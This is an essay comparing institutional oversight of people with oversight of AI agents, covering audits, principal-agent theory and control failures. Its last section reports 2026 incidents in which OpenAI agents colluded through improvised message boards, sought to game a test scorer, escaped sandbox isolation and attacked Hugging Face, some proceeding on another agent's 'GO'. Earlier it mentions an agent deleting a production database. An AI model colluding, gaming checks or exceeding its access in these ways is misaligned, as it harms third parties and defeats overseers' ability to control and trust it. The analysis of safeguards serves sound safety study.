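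Courts provide one answer to the specification gap, because once a problem has appeared, a judge can decide what the parties to a contract meant. A supplier who agreed to provide "100 chairs" and delivered 100 doll's house chairs would probably lose in court, even if the contract didn't mention size. A gatekeeper can check an action only against requirements that somebody has already written, which is why a program that always returns an empty list can pass as a correct sorting program.

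But courts rule after the harm is done, and another judge might have decided differently. They therefore work best when the loser can repair the harm, for example by delivering proper chairs or refunding the money.

Barak also accepts the disadvantage that an obedient AI system will obey bad rules. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is famous for trusting his own judgement over a warning system in 1983, when he decided that its warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. Barak's approach rules out an AI system that would override its chain of command for moral reasons, as he believes Petrov did. He thinks this is worth it because he wants people to decide when to change or break the rules.

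He also argues that people already align corporations without fully understanding them, by holding them to regulations and contracts. This is true of many corporations, but only where somebody is likely to find out when they break the rules.

### When misconduct pays

Economists study this difficulty as the principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully observe what they do. Suppose a homeowner, the principal, pays a builder, the agent, to insulate a wall. Once the plaster is on, she cannot see whether the insulation is there.

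The builder gains *G* by leaving it out. If he has a probability *p* of being caught and would then lose *F*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*pF* > *G*.

If a contractor saves $1,000 by cutting corners and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20,000 to deter him. If the chance is 50 per cent, anything over $2,000 is enough. The penalty includes everything he loses by being caught, such as the money he has to repay and the customers who stop hiring him.

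Large penalties are often impractical. The builder may not have $20,000, and a judge may refuse to ruin him over $1,000 of insulation. Institutions therefore usually have more to gain from raising *p*. The condition also describes a worst case, because it assumes an agent who cares only about what he stands to gain or lose. Many builders would install the insulation even if nobody could check, and human institutions benefit greatly from such people.

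Barak considers detection more important than prevention for the most dangerous uses of AI. He quotes a former colleague, the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who used to say that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. Detection has an advantage against people who have to try repeatedly, because each attempt is another chance to catch them. If a chatbot refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, someone who tries 14 different wordings has a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). But a monitor that notices only 5 per cent of dangerous requests has the same 51 per cent chance of noticing at least one of those attempts.

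Detection also helps with requests that could be innocent. In Barak's example, 90 per cent of the people who ask a certain question about biology have good reasons and 10 per cent may not. Refusing everyone would fail the 90 per cent, while flagging the question for investigation mainly takes investigators' time. Barak acknowledges that it also involves some loss of privacy.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but different wordings of one request may not be. More importantly, an alarm is useful only if somebody can respond before the damage is done. When PocketOS's agent deleted the database, anyone responding to an alarm would have had nine seconds to stop it.

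### Auditing village roads

In 2003 the economist Benjamin Olken was able to change how likely hundreds of village officials were to be audited. An Indonesian government programme, funded by a World Bank loan, was about to pay for roads of sand, rock and gravel in 608 villages on Java. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its annual budget. A team elected by the villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team had to account for its spending at a public meeting before receiving each further instalment, and officials from outside the village supervised the work. Government auditors visited about 4 per cent of villages.

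For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken randomly selected areas containing 283 of the villages. Before construction began, officials in these areas were told that auditors would definitely come. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. They visited one village in each selected area during construction to show that the threat was real.

Olken needed a measure of theft that did not rely on the officials or the auditors. His engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Others on the team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Because some material is always lost during construction, the team also built four short test roads from known quantities and measured them in the same way. On average, 24 per cent of the money villages said they had spent was missing.

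When officials knew that their project would be audited, the share of money that went missing fell by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical project. Olken had considered that corrupt auditors might simply take a share of the stolen money, in which case more audits would not have reduced theft. The fall is good evidence that this was not the main effect. But almost 20 per cent of the money still went missing on projects that officials knew would be audited.

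The deterrence condition helps explain why. Deterrence depends on the chance of being punished, which can be low even when an audit is certain. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. If one audit in ten produced usable proof, for example, the penalty would still have to be ten times the gain to deter theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives of the people running it. Olken takes this as a sign that they may have replaced one kind of corruption with another.

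He also tested monitoring by the villagers themselves, who would benefit from better roads. In some villages his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the public meetings, and in half of these villages it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the average reduction in missing money was small and not statistically significant.

Invitations reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials, which made up about three-quarters of the spending. Olken suggests that villagers had a strong personal reason to check the wages, but each could leave counting the rocks to someone else. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village leaders could otherwise direct them to their own supporters. Monitoring by villagers therefore worked best when they had something to gain from checking and officials couldn't choose who did it.

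### Checking against somebody else's figures

Obtaining the same information from someone else is much cheaper than auditing everyone. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

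Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authorities, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no significant effect on income that third parties also reported, where there was little evasion to deter.

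People underreport cash earnings more often than salaries, and differences in character can't easily explain this, since the same person may have a salary and also earn cash at weekends. If the employer has already reported the salary, the tax office is almost certain to notice a false figure, and even a modest fine makes cheating unprofitable. The employer usually has little reason to help the employee cheat, because reporting the full wage lowers the company's own taxable profit. The tax office can then catch most false salaries by comparing two numbers, without judging anybody's honesty.

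The Indonesian auditors had no such second set of figures. They could inspect the road, but the financial records they checked came largely from the people they suspected. Olken's estimate was independent of those records, but it required a team of engineers and ten holes in every road.

The Danish results are less informative about the very rich, who have the most money to hide and the best advisers to help them hide it. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017) explains that researchers can't use random audits to study evasion by the very wealthy, because the samples contain too few of them and the audits miss sophisticated schemes. A simple random sample of 20,000 taxpayers would include, on average, only two from the richest 0.01 per cent. Extending such results to highly capable AI systems poses a similar problem.

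### The auditors of Gujarat

A well-documented failure of layered oversight occurred in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court concluded that government inspections were not controlling industrial pollution, and it required factories with high pollution potential to submit an independent audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines how these audits worked for small and medium-sized plants.

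Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the system had many safeguards on paper. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, and the team had to renew its certification every two years. It could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. It could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit and have its water and electricity cut off.

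When Duflo and colleagues had engineers repeat the auditors' measurements, they found that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to support a claim of compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

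The regulator considered the reports unreliable and did little with them. Industry representatives then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

These safeguards shared a weakness, because every auditor needed plants to hire it. Certification tested whether auditors were competent, which was not the main problem. The three-year limit replaced one auditor with another that had the same incentive to please the client. The threat of a ban was weak while nobody repeated the measurements. This was a common-cause failure, and more rules of the same kind would probably not have fixed it.

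Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half kept the existing system, while the rest operated under four changes to it.

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor |
| A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees | Auditors depended on the plant for money, and the usual fee didn't cover the work |
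| Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings | Nobody was likely to discover a false reading |
| In the second year, more accurate auditors received higher pay | Careful work brought no reward |

The changes reduced false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 6 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This is some of the best evidence for the argument from human institutions, because only the arrangements around the firms changed.

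The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, for example, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings. The deterrence condition implies the same, because a well-paid auditor has more to lose but *pF* is still zero if nobody checks. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

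The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers chose the auditors and the engineers who checked them. A permanent system would also need a way to keep the engineers honest. Duflo and colleagues reduced the risk of dishonest checks by using engineering colleges that never audited plants of this type and so did not compete for the same clients.

Auditors of company accounts have a similar conflict of interest. Enron, an American energy company, paid the accountants who approved its accounts. Credit-rating agencies, which companies pay to rate their debt, classed Enron's debt as investment grade until days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a body to supervise auditors. Three former heads of the American stock-market regulator had also recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did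 not adopt this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Credit ratings show the same pattern. Duflo and colleagues describe research that compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in force anywhere that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. So a society can know why its oversight is failing and still not fix the cause for decades.

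### How flying became safe

Airlines are the best example of what imperfect people can achieve together. Barak gives a rate of one fatal accident in about 16 million flights, but this is best read as a rough average. At that rate, an industry that makes 40 million flights a year would have only two or three fatal accidents a year, so one bad year could easily double the figure. The long-term trend is more reliable. According to Barak, deaths per passenger-kilometre fell about a hundredfold over 50 years, or halved roughly every seven and a half years.

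Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts also made flying safer, but accident investigation helped engineers find out what needed improving. Airliners carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sounds, so investigators don't have to rely on what the airline or manufacturer tells them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. It neither regulates airlines nor depends on them for money, and it has been independent of the Department of Transportation since the 1970s, so it can criticise the regulator too. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them.

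Like the reforms in Gujarat, these arrangements provide independent information and overseers whom the industry doesn't pay. Aviation has been less safe where it gave up this independence. The American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft until Boeing changed the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes.

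Most institutions rely on being able to survive failures or correct them later. A plane crash is irreversible for the people on board, but the rest of the aviation system survives it. Investigators can find the cause, and airlines can repair other aircraft before they fail in the same way. Similarly, a village that loses a fifth of its road money still gets a road, and a tax office can collect unpaid tax years later. These institutions would all work less well if a single serious failure could end them.

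The institutions also vary widely in reliability. In the audited Indonesian villages, about 80 per cent of the money was accounted for, which is less than one of Barak's nines. The reformed audits in Gujarat avoided a false report of compliance about 94 per cent of the time, which is one nine, while airlines achieve seven nines in completing flights without a fatal accident. These figures measure different things, but they show why "as safe as a human institution" is too vague to be a standard for AI. A developer would have to specify the institution and say whether its level of failure is tolerable for the use in question.

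Institutions don't become more reliable with time unless somebody measures the results. Gujarat's audit system had been running for 13 years when Duflo and colleagues began their experiment, and its auditors were still filing false reports. Aviation had investigators who learned from each crash, but it still needed half a century to cut its failure rate a hundredfold, and Barak doesn't expect AI developers to have that long.

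## Where AI systems differ from the people institutions govern

Institutions rely on facts about people that hardly ever change. For example, no two clerks are identical, a judge can read a contract about as fast as a lawyer can write one, and almost everyone fears prison. Pilots' abilities and weaknesses also stayed much the same over the fifty years in which airlines became about a hundred times safer. Some of these facts don't hold for AI systems, so the safeguards that rely on them become weaker.

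### Copies in separate offices

A company that requires two signatures on a large payment relies on the signatories being different people, so that a fraudster who fools one still has to fool the other separately. If copies of one AI model do both jobs, a message that fools one will probably fool the other. The fraudster can also test a thousand messages on his own copy of the model and send only the one that works, which he couldn't do with a human signatory.

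Madison's scheme has a similar weakness. He expected officials to defend their own branch out of self-interest, but copies of one model have no obvious reason to be rivals. In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects society to reach a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together.

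One remedy is to give the two jobs to different models. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion helped a panel of different models but not a panel of copies of the same model. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same behaviour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1.

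Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a fault can spread between companies that never shared a model. Using different models for the two signatures therefore makes them more independent, but not fully independent. If a person reviews the action before signing, having that person provide one of the signatures should help more.

### Too fast and too many to review

Courts and auditors examine a small share of what people do, usually long afterwards. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and each of its 100 reviewers needs ten minutes to check an action, the reviewers can check 4,800 in an eight-hour day, or about one in 200. The agents will have finished each of those actions before anyone reviews it.

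Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this worse, because a company that insists on close human review will lose business to one that doesn't. Barak is more optimistic about institutions, but in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he agrees that they adapt too slowly to make AI safe by themselves. One of his examples is MD5, a method for detecting changes to a file. Its weaknesses were public in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

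Barak proposes reserving a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power for safety work, including monitoring, so that monitoring grows in proportion to the agents' work. He thinks monitoring may need more computation than the work itself. Reserving this share largely solves the problem of reading everything in time, but the monitors are also AI systems and may share faults with the agents they watch.

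People can also slow down the few actions that matter most. If one in 1,000 of the company's actions is irreversible, its agents could do everything else at full speed and hold about 1,000 actions a day for approval. Each of the 100 reviewers could check their ten in less than two hours. Somebody still has to identify the irreversible actions correctly. PocketOS's agent acted on the false assumption that its deletion would affect only a test environment, so a rule that left this judgement to the agent would not have saved the database.

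### Penalties that may not deter

A builder who leaves out the insulation risks his money and reputation. An AI agent usually owns nothing and can't be imprisoned, and an agent that exists for only one task has no future customers to lose. The penalty *F* in the deterrence condition may therefore be close to zero, in which case even certain detection would not deter the agent.

One reply is to find something else that the agent values. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson suggest in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* that computing power could replace wages in economists' models. They also argue that people will stop using AI systems if they can't hold them to agreements. That is plausible for systems that break agreements early and openly, but it gives little protection against a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

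A more practical reply is to penalise the company that uses the agent. A company that has to pay for the damage has good reason to buy backups and monitors, whatever the agent cares about. This restores much of the deterrent for ordinary losses, but the company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, even if its agents cause $1 trillion of damage.

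Developers can also retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. This removes the fault, so it works even on a model that threats would not deter. But someone has to notice the misconduct first, and a model that aims to avoid retraining has a reason to hide it.

### What contracts leave out

Courts and customs also fill the gaps in agreements. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

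Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons.

| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects |
| Careful drafting is expensive | Careful design is expensive |
| A court couldn't verify some of the facts | Nobody knows how to train a system towards some goals |
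| The parties plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | Designers expect someone else to fill the gap |

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, but one day a vase is in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk round the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, other people would criticise her, and she would feel ashamed. These consequences act as unwritten terms of her contract. Because both sides know about them, the employer can safely leave them out of the written one.

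Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should break the vase if she has to. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think listing all such norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems to predict whether a community would condemn an action in a given situation, and to weigh that predicted condemnation against taking it. This would play the role of shame, which affects people even when nobody is there to punish them.

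Predicting how people would judge a case is much easier now than in 2018. Barak writes that language models are already good at simulating such judgments, and few current chatbots would have trouble with the vase. Getting a system to act on the prediction is harder. After deleting the database, PocketOS's agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, so it could recognise the norms it had broken. People also break rules they know, but they have something to lose when they do.

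Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that tying rewards to measurements can backfire. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model more strongly for what tests measure may make it worse at things they don't measure.

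### When the agent is smarter than the overseer

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get the decision one wants. A minister who can overrule her adviser but can't tell when she should has only formal authority. Overseers of AI systems could end up in the same position. In the oversight games studied by Engels and colleagues, overseers were less likely to succeed as the gap in ability between them and the systems they oversaw grew. Hanson and Christiano disagree about whether research on principal-agent problems gives any reason to expect disaster from such a gap.

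Christiano expects AI to become far better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure. For example, a system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police might reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security, and advisers might only make investors believe they are having an impact. Christiano also worries that some systems would learn to seek influence for its own sake and that people would gradually lose control.

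In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replies that this is a claim about agency failure, which economists have studied extensively. They have found that agents cause more trouble when they can hide what they know and do, when results are noisy, and when agents can easily coordinate, but not that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the "agency rents", the extra gains an agent gets from being hard to monitor, are usually modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king who needs people to manage his kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the boy would do better with stupid advisers.

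Christiano answered that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. A principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks information, and the models do treat a lack of information as costly. He also thought Hanson had overlooked competition between kings. If a neighboring king gets much smarter advisers, the boy has to rely more and more on his own to keep up, and he gives away influence each time.

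*And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, by Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, looks at what happened to real child rulers. Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. A commenter rightly objected that these cases prove little unless child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult ones. Armstrong's stronger point is that economists mostly study agents who work where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal, so their findings may not apply to an agent too powerful to punish.

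Carlier and Davidson searched the research and consulted several economists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. One of the economists, Daniel Garrett, told them it would be easy to model someone who pays for lower carbon dioxide emissions without realising that one way of achieving them would kill everybody. The result would follow so directly from the assumptions that economists have had little reason to study it.

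Christiano also told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AI systems could make people richer while increasing their own share of wealth. Suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of all wealth at first, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while people's grows by 3 per cent. After 70 years, AI systems would control half of all wealth, although people would be about eight times as rich as before. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent gains, but they don't cover what it later does with those gains.

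In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's essay, Hanson said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different. He added that people can object to any theory's assumptions. He is right that no established result predicts disaster from smarter agents. But two papers are far too few to reassure us about a large gap in ability, so principal-agent research leaves the question open.

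### Institutions that no longer need people

The dangers discussed so far come from AI systems that disobey or deceive. *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose co-authors include Ammann, describes a danger that remains even if every system does what its operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army.

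This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Some states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes have been less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would also become less responsive. Norway is a partial counterexample, since its democracy has survived decades of large oil revenues, but Norwegians still pay high taxes and do most of the state's work.

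The army is the most serious case. Even a dictator needs soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of AI systems that always obeyed the chain of command would remove this protection. Barak's choice to leave rule-breaking to people makes sense while many people hold the important posts, but if AI systems fill those posts, hardly anyone is left to refuse. Proving that every system meets its specification would not solve this problem, because an army specified to obey could meet its specification too.

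Kulveit and colleagues see problems with relying on institutions to keep each other in check. If the state taxed AI companies and shared the money among citizens, they argue, citizens would depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics. Christiano made a related point about reversing course in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world will be an AI that doesn't want to be rolled back.

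*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This is a fair point. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, new laws or a collapse in the spending that pays for data centres, and any of these might slow AI down while voters still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that rival countries and companies have strong reasons to keep developing AI regardless.

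Their argument concerns incentives and is hard to test today, but they propose ways to make it testable. One is to measure the share of national income that goes to AI separately from the shares of labour and capital. A rising share would warn people while they could still vote to change course, though it would not prove that they were losing influence.

### Failing for the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people could not learn from failures with a superintelligence as they did in aviation. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to do so will therefore be the first real test of their methods, and if the methods fail, nobody will be able to try again.

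*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a post about this argument, uses the Mars Observer as an example. This American space probe cost $813 million and took eight years from approval to launch. Its controllers lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the long flight, collected in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted.

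The probe's engineers had plenty of experience, but they couldn't repair anything after launch. The example shows how a new combination of conditions can lead careful people to fail. Other probes have reached Mars since then, so the example doesn't show that a failure must be final. Yudkowsky and Soares base that conclusion on their further claim that a failed superintelligence would kill everyone.

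Christiano accepts that some attempt may be critical. But in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the *Irretrievability* post, he objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as though nobody could learn anything from earlier failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment by trial and error beforehand. How much of that still applies will depend on how closely the critical system resembles earlier ones. Barak expects steady, uneven progress without a distinct moment when AGI arrives, which would make each system a fairly good guide to the next. A sudden jump in ability would make the earlier lessons much less useful.

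Barak also disputes that the failure would be final. He gives the example of North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs. With its present weapons, it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. Barak concludes that the harm a hostile superintelligence can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. If defenders have most of the computing power, their AI systems should discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare. He also thinks that very large attacks are disproportionately difficult, so killing everyone would be extremely hard even for a very capable attacker.

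This is a good reply if only one system goes wrong. North Korea's neighbours don't share its aims, but if the most widely used AI model is misaligned, many of the defenders will be running copies with the same fault. And if present training methods usually produce misaligned systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, models from different companies may all be misaligned. Barak's defence therefore works only if most of the powerful systems are already aligned, which is the point in dispute.

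In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single decisive test. They compare AI with earlier general technologies, which spread slowly because people and organisations had to change how they worked. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. They warn that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

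Resilience is useful under both views. A separate backup protects a company from a rogue agent, a criminal or a fire. The gradual spread of AI is less reassuring. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes. If a failure there could be irreversible, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it.

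### What is easier with AI than with people

Some of these differences also help the overseer. A developer can give 3,000 copies of a model the same chance to steal, with no copy remembering the other trials. A bank can't do this with a cashier and an unlocked till. If none of the copies steals, the model probably steals less than once in 1,000 such situations, as long as it doesn't recognise the test. The developer can also change one detail, such as the name on a loan application, and see whether the decision changes. A loan officer who had just decided on the first application would recognise the second.

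Correcting an AI system can also be much faster. Reforming Gujarat's pollution audits meant changing the incentives of many separate firms. A developer that finds a fault in a model can retrain it once and replace every copy it controls. But the update can introduce a new fault into all of them at once, so it is safest to try it on a few copies first.

An overseer can record everything an agent writes and examine the model's internal activity, which no employer can do with a person's thoughts. So far this access has been less useful than expected, because the AuditBench tools have had mixed results and models' reasoning has become less readable. Other AI systems can read the records as fast as the agent produces them, though.

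Copying may also reduce what agents can gain at their owners' expense. Carlier and Davidson point out that copying an AI system is much easier than training another skilled worker, so an owner could let several systems compete for a task and choose the one that demands least. This should work well between different models, but copies of one model might not compete at all.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of alignment. If people can overrule the system, a badly aligned one loses more from being overruled than a well-aligned one, because its preferred actions are further from what people want. An overseer would have to look at which decisions the system referred to people, not just how many, since a clever system could ask often about harmless matters and never about the action it was hiding.

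Lawyers and engineers have begun to adapt institutions to agents of this kind. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from the economics of principal-agent problems and the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and regards both as robust frameworks for many of the new problems. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the same economics to AI systems in which a supervising agent divides a task among specialised agents and combines their answers. Each specialist has information the supervisor lacks. This is harmless while all the agents share a goal, but an agent with a different goal can use its information to mislead the supervisor.

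The designer of such a system can decide what each agent sees and which agents may exchange messages, whereas a manager can't stop two clerks from talking over lunch. This control could make separate checks more independent than they are in most human offices, if the separation holds. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate.

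## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about safeguards

Some OpenAI agents found a way to communicate while working in sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers the company uses for training and testing. The sandboxes were meant to keep many of them away from the internet and from each other. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them reach a shared service that stored software packages. On 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on this service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. In July, agents used a second such board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

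### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off several of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The main protection for everyone else was therefore the isolation of the sandboxes.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board.

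Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of these used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

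Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

The models' own training was also a safeguard, and it worked in some cases. Several agents read the board, called the plan unethical and declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others noticed that Hugging Face had nothing to do with their task and attacked it anyway. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Because hundreds of agents could join the attack, it could proceed even if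 some refused.

### Warnings that stopped nothing

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

On 26 June, agents in an earlier round of ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. It continued for another week, until the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July.

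OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. This wiped the message board as a side effect. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new board and were back on the internet, using flaws that nobody had known about.

For the most dangerous uses of AI, Barak prefers safeguards that detect misuse to safeguards that block it. The alarm of 27 June came within a day, but it failed because the people who received it misjudged the danger. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop a run.

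Hugging Face responded faster. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July and it cut off their access on 13 July, according to Philipp Dubach's account, which is based on the company's own timeline. By then they had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

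OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security monitor raised an alarm on 19 July, when agents were taking over one of the company's research clusters. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Comparing two independent sets of records revealed what had happened, just as comparing a Danish employer's wage report with a false tax return reveals the error.

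Stopping the models also took time. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known work with the family of research models responsible for most of the attack, but it found another version still running on 29 July. A developer can quickly replace every copy of a faulty model only if it knows where the copies are.

### Safeguards that weren't running

OpenAI had other safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but it hadn't applied them to this test. When it later repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. OpenAI also used monitors to read models' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations.

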